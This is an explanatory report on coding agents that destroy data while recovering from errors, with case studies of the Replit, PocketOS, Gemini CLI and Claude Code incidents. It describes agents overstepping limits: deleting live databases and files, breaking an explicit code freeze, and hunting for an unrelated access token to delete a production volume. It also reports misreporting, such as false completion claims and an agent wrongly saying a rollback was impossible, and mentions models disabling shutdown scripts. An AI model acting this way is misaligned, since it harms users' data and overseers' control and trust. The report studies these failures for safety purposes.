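# Destructive over-recovery by coding agents: deleted databases, wiped directories and forced overwrites

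## How coding agents respond to errors, and what counts as over-recovery

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading and changing files, running commands and calling online services. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs, write features and set up servers, often without supervision. The agents frequently run into errors, such as a missing file, a failed command or a password that no longer works. Usually the agent reads the error and tries something else, and the user never hears about it. Occasionally, what it tries next destroys data. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions one of the better-known cases, in which an agent from the company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task in 2025.

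A coding agent over-recovers when its response to an obstacle does more damage than the obstacle did, or than stopping would have done. An obstacle is anything that stops the agent's current step, such as an error message, a failed command, missing access or a conflicting file. The agent is trying to repair something, and the attempted repair causes the harm. This is easier to understand given how little happens between an error message and the agent's next command.

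### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and other products work in much the same way. A program called the harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model either replies to the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a directory. If it requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which again either replies or requests a command. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

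The model doesn't access the disk directly. It works only from text, and an error is added to the end of the prompt like any other output. The basic loop doesn't halt on errors. It halts when the model writes to the user instead of requesting another command, and Bolin notes that this message can be a question. An agent that meets an obstacle can therefore stop and ask with a single message, but nothing in the loop leads it to do so.

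A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session exceeds that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can get lost this way. An early instruction not to touch the customer table, for example, may be missing later in the session.

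None of this is a defect in ordinary use. Suppose a developer types "fix the failing invoice test" and goes to make coffee. The agent runs the tests, and the output complains of a missing library. It installs the library and runs the tests again. Now the invoice test starts, but reports a total of 19.99 where it expected 20.00. The agent finds the function that adds up the invoice, sees that it rounds each line before adding, changes the order, and runs the tests a third time. They pass. There were two failures on the way and the developer heard of neither, which is exactly what the developer wanted. An agent that had stopped at the missing library would have saved nobody any work. (Anthropic's guide walks through a similar request in six steps, and the first is to run the tests to see what fails. The error is where the work begins.)

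Suppose instead that the tests don't start because a table named "invoices" already exists in the database. Deleting and recreating the table clears the error, and many programmers would do this on a scratch database used only for tests. But if the configuration file points to the company's live database, the same command deletes the company's invoices. The agent may see identical text in both cases, so it would have to think of checking the configuration file to tell them apart.

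Some evidence suggests that coding agents tend to run commands rather than ask questions when they are stuck. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, a 2026 study of operational failures in coding assistants, found that the agents in its incidents mostly fell back on unauthorised changes to the environment and false claims of completion, and seldom halted. The study covers only cases that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail.

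### What a command can destroy

Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the same terminal, including commands that delete files. The command `rm -rf`, followed by a directory name, deletes the directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the recycle bin. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report published with the model on its abilities, tests and risks, lists `rm -rf` and three Git commands as operations that a harmless-sounding request such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" may involve.

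Most software teams use Git to keep track of versions. The files as they currently stand on someone's disk are the working copy, and the history is a chain of saved snapshots, called commits. The harm a mistake does depends largely on which of these it affects. *Undoing Things*, a chapter of Git's handbook, says that users can almost always recover work they have committed, but that anything they lose without having committed it is "likely never to be seen again".

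A hard reset (`git reset --hard`) moves a branch to a chosen commit, usually an earlier one, and makes the working copy match. According to Git's manual page for the command, this discards any changes to tracked files since that commit. The commits it leaves behind survive for a while. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* shows an example of recovering one by finding it in the reflog, a running record of where the user's copy has pointed, and attaching a new branch to it. Even if the reflog is gone, a check of the whole database (`git fsck --full`) still lists commits that nothing points to, until Git's periodic clean-up removes them after some months. Edits that were never committed can't be recovered in these ways, which makes `git clean -xfd` dangerous because it deletes files that Git does not track.

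Teams share their history through a common repository on a server. Git normally rejects an upload that would replace commits missing from the uploader's copy, because those commits are probably a colleague's work. A force push (`git push --force`) turns off that check, which can cause the shared repository to lose commits, according to Git's manual. Hard resets and force pushes are forced overwrites because they replace files or shared history despite changes that would otherwise block the replacement.

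Databases do not usually keep a history of this kind, so protecting them depends on separation and backups. Companies tend to run a production system, which customers use, and a separate staging system for testing, so that a mistake in staging does little harm. The separation fails if the settings are wrong, because test code that contains the production database's address will connect to that database. Backups help if they are recent and if the command that deletes the original cannot also delete them. Access tokens are strings of characters that work like passwords for programs. An agent that holds a token can do whatever the token allows on the online service, which may be much more than the task needs. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so that the user can go back, but Anthropic says these snapshots cannot cover databases, deployments or other remote systems.

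The last barrier is the permission prompt, where the harness shows the user the next command and waits for approval. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still described a default in which every file write and shell command needed approval. Developers could not leave a large job running unattended under that default, so some turned the prompts off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users who kept the prompts accepted 93% of them, and the company worried that people stop reading what they approve. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, where a second model screens most actions and a command may run without the user seeing a prompt. Codex relies more on a sandbox, where commands by default have no network access and can edit only the current project. According to OpenAI, the user can let a command run outside the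 sandbox when it does not work inside. Requests for wider access therefore tend to reach the user just after a failure.

### Three tests

A destructive action deletes, overwrites or corrupts data the user did not agree to lose. It counts as over-recovery only if the agent took it in response to an obstacle and had a safer option: stopping, asking the user, or rechecking what it was about to delete.

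The hardest of these criteria to establish is that the agent acted in response to the obstacle. A deletion can follow an error without being caused by it, and the evidence is usually a log of commands interspersed with the model's own commentary. A log in which the agent reads that a table already exists and deletes it two lines later is about as clear as such evidence gets. It is easier to establish that a less damaging response was available, because the agent can end any turn with a question. However, an agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask, and one that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse state than if it had continued.

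The closest concept in the research literature is the "accidental meltdown", which *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) defines as unsafe behaviour by an agent trying to recover from a benign error, such as a missing file or a refused permission, with no attacker involved. Like destructive over-recovery, an accidental meltdown starts with an obstacle, but it can cause many kinds of harm, including leaking sensitive data, evading a website's limits on automated requests, and digging up personal information about someone. Most of these destroy nothing. Destructive over-recovery is the subset of accidental meltdowns in which data is lost.

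Qu and colleagues draw their line in a different place. They call an operation *op* overeager if

op ∉ A, and either W(op) ≠ ∅ or R(op) ∩ S ≠ ∅

where A is the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly, W(op) is whatever the operation changes, R(op) is whatever it reads, and S is a list, fixed in advance, of sensitive places such as the folder that holds login keys. (The notation here is slightly simpler than theirs.) In words: the agent did something outside its authority, and it either changed something or looked where it should not have. No obstacle appears in the formula. In their leading example a user asks for a tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, and one, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the credentials for a production system. Three of the four agent products in the example deleted it. Nothing had failed beforehand; the agents simply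 read the request too broadly. That is destructive and overeager, and it is not over-recovery.

Only some of the incidents that Anthropic describes in its account of auto mode count as over-recovery. One agent, asked to clean up old branches, issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, but it had not met any obstacle. Another met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. That was a bad response to a clear obstacle, but no data was lost. If the agent had found a token and used it to delete something to get past the error, the case would have passed all three tests.

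Anthropic also sorts dangerous actions by cause. An agent may take more initiative than the user would approve, misjudge what an action will affect, be hijacked by planted instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. Over-recovery can come from either of the first two. An agent might delete a file because it judged the file to be in the way, or wipe a shared database that it mistook for a test copy. The tests do not distinguish between these causes, and the definition should not either, because the agent's reasons are much of what researchers want to find out.

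Plain accidents differ from over-recovery, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice because the public often learns little beyond the damage. On November 6, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, posted a screenshot of a conversation with Claude. He had asked it to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional law notes, then gone to lunch. In a reply reproduced by NDTV, Claude said it had deleted the final syllabus for fall 2026 and all the top-level class notes from 2023 "by accident". It also reported finding one wrong citation, to page 485 instead of 484. Claude had not yet edited the notes. Baude restored everything from Dropbox.

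Claude deleted a year of Baude's class notes, although he said online that he had only asked it to update page numbers in old notes, as IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记* reports. It is unclear whether Claude was responding to an obstacle. newmoney's *Καθηγητής ζήτησε μια απλή διόρθωση και η AI διέγραψε τις σημειώσεις* notes that neither the Claude feature involved nor the sequence of actions behind the deletion is known. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* treats the case as an accident and contrasts it with deletions caused by misplaced initiative. That may well be right, though the main evidence is Claude's own message. The same article quotes Claude offering to "retry from the browser pane", so something had perhaps failed, but the failed step may have been an attempt to recover the files. Claude might have removed a locked document to write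 a new version, or it might just as easily have made a mistake in a clean-up command without any earlier error. Until somebody publishes the log, the case is best classed as an accident.

### Clearing an obstacle with nothing to gain

Over-recovery needs a careful definition because it bears on how to interpret AI behavior beyond cases of lost files. When a model in a shutdown experiment disables the script that is about to switch it off, it may have a survival drive, a tendency to protect its own continued operation regardless of the task. But the script is also in the way of the task, so the model may have only a task-completion drive, a learned tendency to keep going until the assigned task looks finished, whatever the obstacle. An observer who sees only the disabled script cannot tell which drive was at work.

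A table that already exists raises no such difficulty, because deleting it does not keep the agent running. If anything, clearing the error ends the run sooner, since the work in Bolin's loop stops when the model reports that it has finished. There is also little sign so far that such deletions serve a hidden purpose. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it did not then see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice, though it tests every model for this before release. Cases of over-recovery therefore show how far an agent will go to remove an obstacle when its own continuation is not at stake. Measuring how often this happens, how severe it gets and what triggers it would provide a baseline. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the behavior in a shutdown experiment needs a survival drive to explain it.

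## Deleting the thing that blocks the task: the Replit and PocketOS databases

The Replit and PocketOS deletions are documented well enough to trace each one from the obstacle, through what the agent inferred and the command it ran, to the result. Companies with access to the logs have confirmed some steps, users vouch for others, and a few rest only on what the agent wrote when its user demanded an explanation. The agent's account deserves the least trust, because a language model that has to explain its own conduct will produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason played any part. But that account is also the main source for what the agent was reacting to.

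### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a browser-based service in which users describe an app in ordinary language and an agent writes, tests and publishes it, a practice called vibe coding. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) gives a day-by-day account of Jason Lemkin's trial of the service. Lemkin, an investor who doesn't program, founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He started on 10 July 2025, wanting a web app built around a database of business contacts, and at first he was delighted. On 17 July he wrote that he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days and wasn't even angry about it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

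There had been warnings. By Rebholz's timeline the agent had already overwritten the app's database without asking on 13 July, and it kept adding invented data. Lemkin tried to protect his progress with a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. On Replit he could only impose one in words. The project's file of standing instructions, `replit.md`, contained a ban on further changes without explicit permission and a requirement to show every proposed change first. SaaStr's own account of the incident adds eleven separate warnings in capital letters. (That number may belong to a different complaint. The Register quotes Lemkin using it in a video about other errors, including a database of 4,000 fictional people.)

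On 18 July the contacts were gone. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* and Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* both transcribe a message in which the agent reported the loss as a discovery. It said that the system had worked when Lemkin last logged in, that the database now appeared empty, and that something must have cleared it in between. In later messages the agent took the blame, writing that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. It added that it had thought the command was safe because a tool called Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". PC Gamer reproduces a list of events that the agent drew up for Lemkin, which also puts the empty query results before the destructive command.

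If the tables were already empty when the agent looked, the command it ran next can't have emptied them. Most news reports described an agent that panicked and wiped a database, which doesn't explain where the data went.

Drizzle's push compares the table layout described in an app's code with the layout of the real database, then alters the database to match. This can destroy data, for instance when the code no longer mentions a table that still holds records. Drizzle's documentation lists one option that prints the planned changes without applying them and another, `--force`, that automatically accepts every change that loses data. But `db:push` is a shortcut defined in the project's own settings, which Lemkin didn't publish, so outsiders can't tell whether it included `--force`. If Drizzle really had found no changes to make, the push should have done nothing.

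At least two explanations would make the story consistent. The queries may have come back empty for a harmless reason, such as a bug or a wrong connection, while the records were still intact, and the push then destroyed them. That fits the agent's later claim, reported by PC Gamer, that the command had dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones. Alternatively, something may have emptied the tables earlier, possibly another command by the same agent, and the push was a failed attempt to repair them. The agent might then have blamed the push because Lemkin asked leading questions. One of them, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, began "So you deleted our entire database without permission".

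Lemkin's whereabouts are weak evidence about whether the push deleted the records. According to a Fast Company report excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he ordered the freeze and later returned to find the records erased. But according to the agent's account, transcribed by 80 Level, he said "No" and "Stop" immediately after the command. If both accounts are correct and describe the same session, he was present for the push and the data was already gone. That would suggest the push didn't delete the data, though this relies on the agent's memory of the conversation. The incident is over-recovery, as defined in the last section, only if the push destroyed intact records. Otherwise, an agent deleted a database and the trigger is unknown.

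The firmest evidence comes from Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, whose company could look at the logs. In a post of 20 July that NDTV reproduced, he wrote that Replit's agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. He named neither the command nor what led up to it. He promised a post-mortem, but Replit doesn't appear to have published one, and The Stack points out that Lemkin never posted his prompts or the full sequence of events. The figures for the loss, 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, first appeared in the agent's own admission, and SaaStr repeated them after it had the data back. Lemkin added to the uncertainty by telling Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, because he would have found that "it was wrong". He may have meant its claim that the loss was permanent.

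Replit's rollback feature restored the database on 19 July, although the agent had told Lemkin that this was impossible. The stakes were also lower than the headlines suggested. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports Lemkin's remark that the data was real but the app was a demonstration, and The Stack considered "production" something of an overstatement.

The agent could reach live records while working "in development", as Masad put it, because Replit at the time gave each app a single database for previewing, testing and live use. SaaStr admits that it had never imagined this. Masad announced that Replit was rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases, with staging environments to follow, as well as a planning mode in which the agent could talk with the user without changing anything. Replit's current documentation describes a development database,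 which the agent can edit, and a production database, which it can't. But when the user publishes the app, any tables or columns that the agent added or deleted in development are added or deleted in production too.

### PocketOS, April 2026

Nine months later, another agent deleted a live database at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The obstacle is clearer than in the Replit case, and a second company has confirmed the command. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. PocketOS hosted its databases on Railway, a cloud provider.

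Crane's account puts the PocketOS deletion on Friday, 24 April, as does the AI Incident Database, but the date varies between outlets. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted on X on 25 April, he writes that it happened "yesterday afternoon", and he places it the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) files the incident under 27 April.

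According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key on one side didn't match what the other side expected. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's name for the disk storage attached to a service such as a database. It had no credential for this, so it searched the files on the machine and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway instructions. The request contained the operation `volumeDelete` and a volume's identifier. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups stored with it were gone.

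Crane doesn't explain why the agent would delete a volume to fix a mismatched password, but the likely reason is that some database programs save their password to disk when they first start and ignore later changes to the settings file. When the saved password no longer matches the settings, a developer can delete the volume and let the database start again with the new password. This is an ordinary fix for an empty test database. If the agent was following the same steps, it applied them to the wrong volume.

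Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, includes the same request that Crane published. It confirms that the request arrived with a valid token and that Railway's API carried it out. This corroborates Crane on the command and its target, but the credential mismatch rests only on his word and the agent's later agreement, since he published no transcript of the session. The OECD's AI-written summary attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, which would mean that no obstacle was involved. But Crane was much closer to the event, and Abdelwahab broadly supports his account that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that it took deletion for a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated.

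The least certain part of the account is what the agent thought it was deleting. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote a widely quoted "confession" saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It said it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume, or read Railway's documentation. This is believable, because an agent that knew the volume was live would have had little reason to expect that wiping it would fix a staging login. But the agent wrote the confession after learning what it had deleted, when a mistaken guess was the obvious explanation to give.

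On a Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored his most recent usable backup, which was three months old, and spent the day helping his clients reconstruct the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The OECD's summary and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both report a 30-hour outage. But Crane wrote in his post that he had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data, and that his clients were already working again, with large gaps in their records.

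Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data, a better outcome than early coverage had suggested. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not customers set up their own, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

### The same mistake twice

Laid side by side, the two sequences look alike, although the evidence for them differs a good deal.

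| Step | Replit | Evidence | PocketOS | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Queries return no records | Agent's account | Credentials in staging don't match | Crane and the agent's account |
| Inference | The push is safe | Agent's account | The deletion will affect staging only | Agent's account |
| Command | `npm run db:push` | Agent's account | `volumeDelete`, with a token meant for web domains | Crane, confirmed by Railway |
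| Result | Live contacts deleted, later restored | Lemkin, confirmed by Masad | Live database deleted, later restored | Crane, confirmed by Railway |

The PocketOS volume was storing data as it should, and the problem was a mismatch between two credentials. The agent treated the volume as the fault and deleted it. The Replit case is less clear-cut, because an empty result does suggest that something is wrong with the tables. But when records seem to be missing, the database may still hold them, so an agent shouldn't start by changing it. The Replit agent could safely have counted the rows or checked which database the app had connected to.

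Both agents also underestimated what their commands would affect. The Replit agent called its command safe, and the PocketOS agent thought its command would affect only staging. Each could have tested its assumption without changing anything. Drizzle can print its plan before acting, and the PocketOS agent listed the checks it had skipped. Abdelwahab thinks agents are especially prone to this error because they often don't accurately understand the difference between production and staging, and an API may treat the two identically. Unlike someone who works at the company, an agent has to find out which database the customers depend on.

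Neither agent stopped to ask, though asking would have been easy. Lemkin had told his agent in writing to ask first, and he seems to have been at his keyboard. Crane's agent at PocketOS had a second chance to stop when it found that it lacked the access to delete anything. Missing access is one of the clearest signs that a step lies outside an agent's job, but this agent treated it as another obstacle, searched for a credential, and used the one it found. The agent in Anthropic's account of auto mode also went looking for a credential after an authentication error, but it didn't destroy anything.

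There is fairly good evidence that the PocketOS deletion meets all three tests for over-recovery, though the obstacle is less certain because only Crane and the agent describe it. The Replit deletion meets them only if the agent's account is right and the push did the damage. Either way, the Replit agent clearly broke an explicit instruction.

Both agents ran on Claude models, but two incidents selected by publicity can't support conclusions about one model or show whether other developers' models delete data like this more or less often. heise online reports that Lemkin's agent was running on Claude Sonnet 4 by then, after a switch from Opus 4, apparently to save money, while The Stack describes a combination of the two. Crane anticipated the objection that he should have bought a better model, and answered that he was already paying for the best one on the market.

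### Was the infrastructure at fault?

Crane was angrier at Railway than at the agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). His main complaints were that Railway's API would erase a production volume on a single request without confirmation, that a token made for managing web domains could also delete databases, and that Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups.

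Railway conceded much of this. Abdelwahab writes that deletion through the API was immediate and irreversible, while deletion through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. The company has since extended the delay to the API and the backups. Railway had reason to know of the danger of immediate deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway support thread, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee repeats the warning in the API's documentation that `volumeDelete` is immediate and permanent, and adds that the 48-hour window covers only the dashboard.

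Crane maintains that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to one project and limited to one environment, and that the one the agent used had the broadest scope because the token-creation flow didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent from deleting the production volume. But Crane needed a token that permitted domain changes and forbade deletions, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe one. The project and workspace tokens he lists differ in where they work. Some of Railway's other customers also blamed Crane. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked the company about its plans, and another user replied that anyone who didn't leave a production key in a random file should be fine.

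Much the same argument applies to Replit. If Lemkin's app had used separate test and production databases, the agent would have emptied the test copy and he would have lost a few minutes. Rebholz thinks the most basic development practices would have prevented the incident. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* that developers should never rely on AI guardrails alone and that they already have familiar controls they can enforce.

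There are good reasons to hold this view. People deleted live databases by mistake long before there were agents, and engineers learned to build systems that survive it. Written instructions are a poor substitute for such systems. Lemkin's freeze failed again on 20 July, seconds after he had posted that nobody could enforce one. The rule that Crane's agent quoted as one it had broken prohibited destructive Git commands, so it didn't cover a request to Railway's API. Crane himself concluded that system prompts are only advisory, so enforcement has to be built into the API and the tokens.

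The infrastructure explains why the damage was so large. It doesn't explain why the agent sent the command. A rough way to separate the two is to write the expected loss from a session as

expected loss = p × L

where p is the chance that the agent issues a destructive command nobody asked for, and L is the average loss when it does. Delayed deletion and separate backups shrink L. They leave p where it was. Suppose the PocketOS agent had guessed right and the volume had belonged to staging alone. It would still have deleted storage that nobody had asked it to delete, using a credential issued for something else. Crane would have lost some test data and might never have noticed.

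As Abdelwahab remarks, the API would have accepted the same request from a deployment script, but a script deletes a volume only if somebody has written that step into it. A powerful token forgotten in an unrelated file is harmless if the script never reads that file. The token became dangerous at PocketOS because the agent searched for a way past an obstacle. Railway had built its API on the assumption that whoever sends a request means it, and Abdelwahab admits that agents are stretching such assumptions. The agent's conduct was therefore part of what made the infrastructure unsafe, and it makes little sense to treat the agent and the infrastructure as rival explanations.

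Narrower tokens are a slightly different remedy because they make the command fail. The agent might then stop and report the problem, or it might look for a stronger token, as the PocketOS agent did when it lacked one. We can't tell from these incidents which is more likely, because both systems accepted the agent's final command.

The size of a loss is therefore a poor measure of how far an agent will go to clear an obstacle. An agent that sent `volumeDelete` to an empty test disk would have made the same decision, but no newspaper would have covered it. Deletions become public when an agent makes a bad decision on a system that can't contain the damage, so the famous cases are better evidence about L than about p. A baseline for obstacle removal has to count all such decisions, including those that a backup or a token with limited permissions made harmless.

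## Working around a failure with a false picture of the files: wiped directories

An agent can also destroy data without deciding to delete anything. On 21 July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI lost nearly all the files in a user's folder while trying to move them. It had run into a small obstacle and chosen a sensible workaround, but it acted as if it had created a folder that didn't exist, without checking that the folder was there.

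### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Gemini CLI is an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* identifies the user, Anuraag Gupta, as a product lead at the security firm Cyware who says he is not a developer. He was comparing the agent with Claude Code. According to a news article summarizing his post-mortem in the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder while working inside it, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.

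The agent ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, but no folder appeared. A failed `mkdir` normally prints an error, so either the harness didn't pass the error to the model or the model overlooked it. The agent then started moving files.

The Windows `move` command does two different jobs. If the destination is an existing folder, `move` puts the file inside it. If nothing with that name exists, `move` treats the destination as a new name for the file. Suppose a folder contains `notes.txt`, `app.py` and `data.csv`, and an agent wants all three in a folder called `new`:

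| Command | What the agent expects | What Windows does | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mkdir new` | An empty folder called `new` | Creates nothing | All three files |
| `move notes.txt new` | The notes are in the folder | Renames the notes to `new` | `new` (the notes), `app.py`, `data.csv` |
| `move app.py new` | The program joins them | Overwrites `new` with the program | `new` (the program), `data.csv` |
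| `move data.csv new` | The data joins them | Overwrites `new` with the data | `new` (the data) |

With *n* files, this procedure destroys *n* − 1 of them and leaves the last one under the wrong name. Only the first step has to fail. Each move then succeeds as a renaming, so an agent that looks only for error messages will conclude that the moves worked. *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, by Gupta (posting as anuraag2601), includes the agent's closing message, in which it admitted to move commands that it had "misinterpreted as successful".

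Gupta couldn't find the new folder, and the old one was empty, so he asked the agent to put everything back. LatestLY's *Gemini AI Blunder* reports that the agent kept trying to move files out of the folder that didn't exist. In the example above, that would mean trying to move `new\notes.txt` when `new` is a single file containing the data. These attempts did no further harm, but they couldn't work because they relied on the same false assumption that had caused the loss. The agent reviewed its commands only after several failures, and then concluded that `mkdir` had probably failed.

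Gupta concluded that the agent lacked a read-after-write check, which means looking at the result of a change before relying on it. The agent may not have been fully able to do this itself. In its closing message, it said that security limits kept it from searching outside the project folder. If the new folder was supposed to be outside, as the empty old folder suggests, the agent could write to a place it couldn't inspect. It could still have moved one file and asked Gupta to check the result, since the first move only renamed the file and lost no data.

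Gupta's case meets the definition of over-recovery if the agent created the folder to get around the failed renaming. Being unable to rename a folder is a minor inconvenience, and the agent could have told Gupta to do it himself. But the Mashable report that Slashdot reproduces says Gupta asked the agent to move the files to a new folder. In that version, creating the folder was part of the job, and the only obstacle was the failed `mkdir`. The agent didn't notice that failure, so it couldn't have been trying to work around it, and the loss would be an accident. The version with the failed renaming is probably right, because it is more detailed and draws on Gupta's own analysis. Outsiders can check it against his bug report and what the AI Incident Database calls a purported record of the full session, both linked in the database's *Incident 1178* (2025).

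### A cleanup script that followed the links

In September 2026 Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in less than two minutes. The developer, whom the agent called Craig, wanted eleven repairs to his software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told the agent to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the repairs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing.

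TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* explains that the script `build_mirror.py` couldn't refresh the mirror in place. The agent therefore wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror first. Clearing out a stale copy before making a new one is normal, and it would have been harmless if the mirror had contained only copies.

But the mirror also contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location on the computer. These pointed to Craig's live files, presumably to avoid duplicating them. A program that opens a junction and deletes its contents is deleting the originals.

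The agent knew about linked folders, at least in part, because its script had safeguards against deleting them. TechRadar says that these protected the junctions themselves but missed the folders nested below them. Suppose `mirror\prices` is a junction to `live\prices`, which contains an ordinary folder called `2019`. A script that checks whether each folder is a junction will spare `prices`. If it still looks inside, it will treat `2019` as an ordinary folder, because only the link itself is marked as a junction. The script will then delete `2019`, which exists only in the live project. A safe script would have refused to follow junctions, or would have worked out the real location of every folder before touching it.

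The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and were what the agent had set out to delete:

55,550 − 7,332 = 48,218

About 87% of what it deleted was therefore live work. The script deleted roughly 540 files a second, so Craig would have had little chance of reading the output and stopping it in time.

Git couldn't restore the files either. It keeps the local repository in the project's `.git` folder, and the script deleted that folder's `objects`, which stores the contents of every saved version; `refs`, which records which commit each branch points to; and `logs`, which contains the reflog. Without them, neither of the recovery methods in Git's handbook can work. The index, Git's list of tracked files, survived, but the contents of thousands of those files were gone. Craig admitted in his post that he hadn't been using GitHub properly. A recent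 copy on another computer would have saved most of the project.

The only source for this story is a Reddit post, since deleted, and nobody seems to have published the script. The post's exact figures probably come from the agent's report of the damage. If the post is accurate, this is the clearest case of over-recovery among the wiped directories. A script failed, and the agent's replacement for it destroyed the files. The agent had a safer option, which was to build the new mirror in an empty folder and leave the old one in place, using some extra disk space.

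The partial safeguard also strongly suggests that the agent was trying to keep the live files, since an agent willing to sacrifice them for the mirror would have had no reason to write a safeguard. The attempt failed because the agent was wrong about what its code would do.

### A live database in the place of a disposable one

The same kind of mistake can destroy the contents of a database. In late July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database, hosted by Supabase. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and let the agent study the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's layout on its own. Within ten minutes, the agent had reset all 22 tables.

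The command was `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma manages a database's layout through migrations, a series of files that each describe one change, and `diff` compares two layouts. To work out what layout a folder of migrations would produce, Prisma needs a shadow database, a disposable one that it can empty before replaying the migrations from the beginning. The agent gave it the address of the live database, so Prisma emptied that database and rebuilt it from an out-of-date migrations folder. This deleted nearly 130 records of software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, the user accounts and the reviews. The `BlogPost` and `ApiKey` tables disappeared entirely because the old migrations did not include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild parts of the site.

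Antipov's article first says that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. Its more detailed description supports a weaker claim, that Prisma treated the database as disposable because of the option the agent had used. The agent may have correctly identified the address as the live site's and been wrong only about what Prisma does to a shadow database. An agent could avoid that mistake by reading Prisma's documentation, but the documentation wouldn't show which of the developer's databases was live.

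On the published evidence, this was an accident rather than over-recovery. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes the agent as repairing the project's layout when it ran the command, but neither account mentions an error or a refusal that the agent was trying to get past. There could well have been one. Prisma requires a shadow database when it has to read a migrations folder, so an agent that had left out the address might have received an error and filled in the only address it had. That would be over-recovery, and a log would show whether it happened.

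### GPT-5.6 Sol and the home directory

Earlier that month, users of OpenAI's Codex had begun to complain that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's newest model, was deleting things nobody had asked it to delete. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, describes three of the complaints. Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost a production database when the model decided to run "destructive integration tests". Joey Kudish reported that it had deleted files it should have left alone. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, adds that after finishing Kudish's job, the model started a cleanup he hadn't requested and passed the wrong path to a subagent, a second agent it had started to do part of the work.

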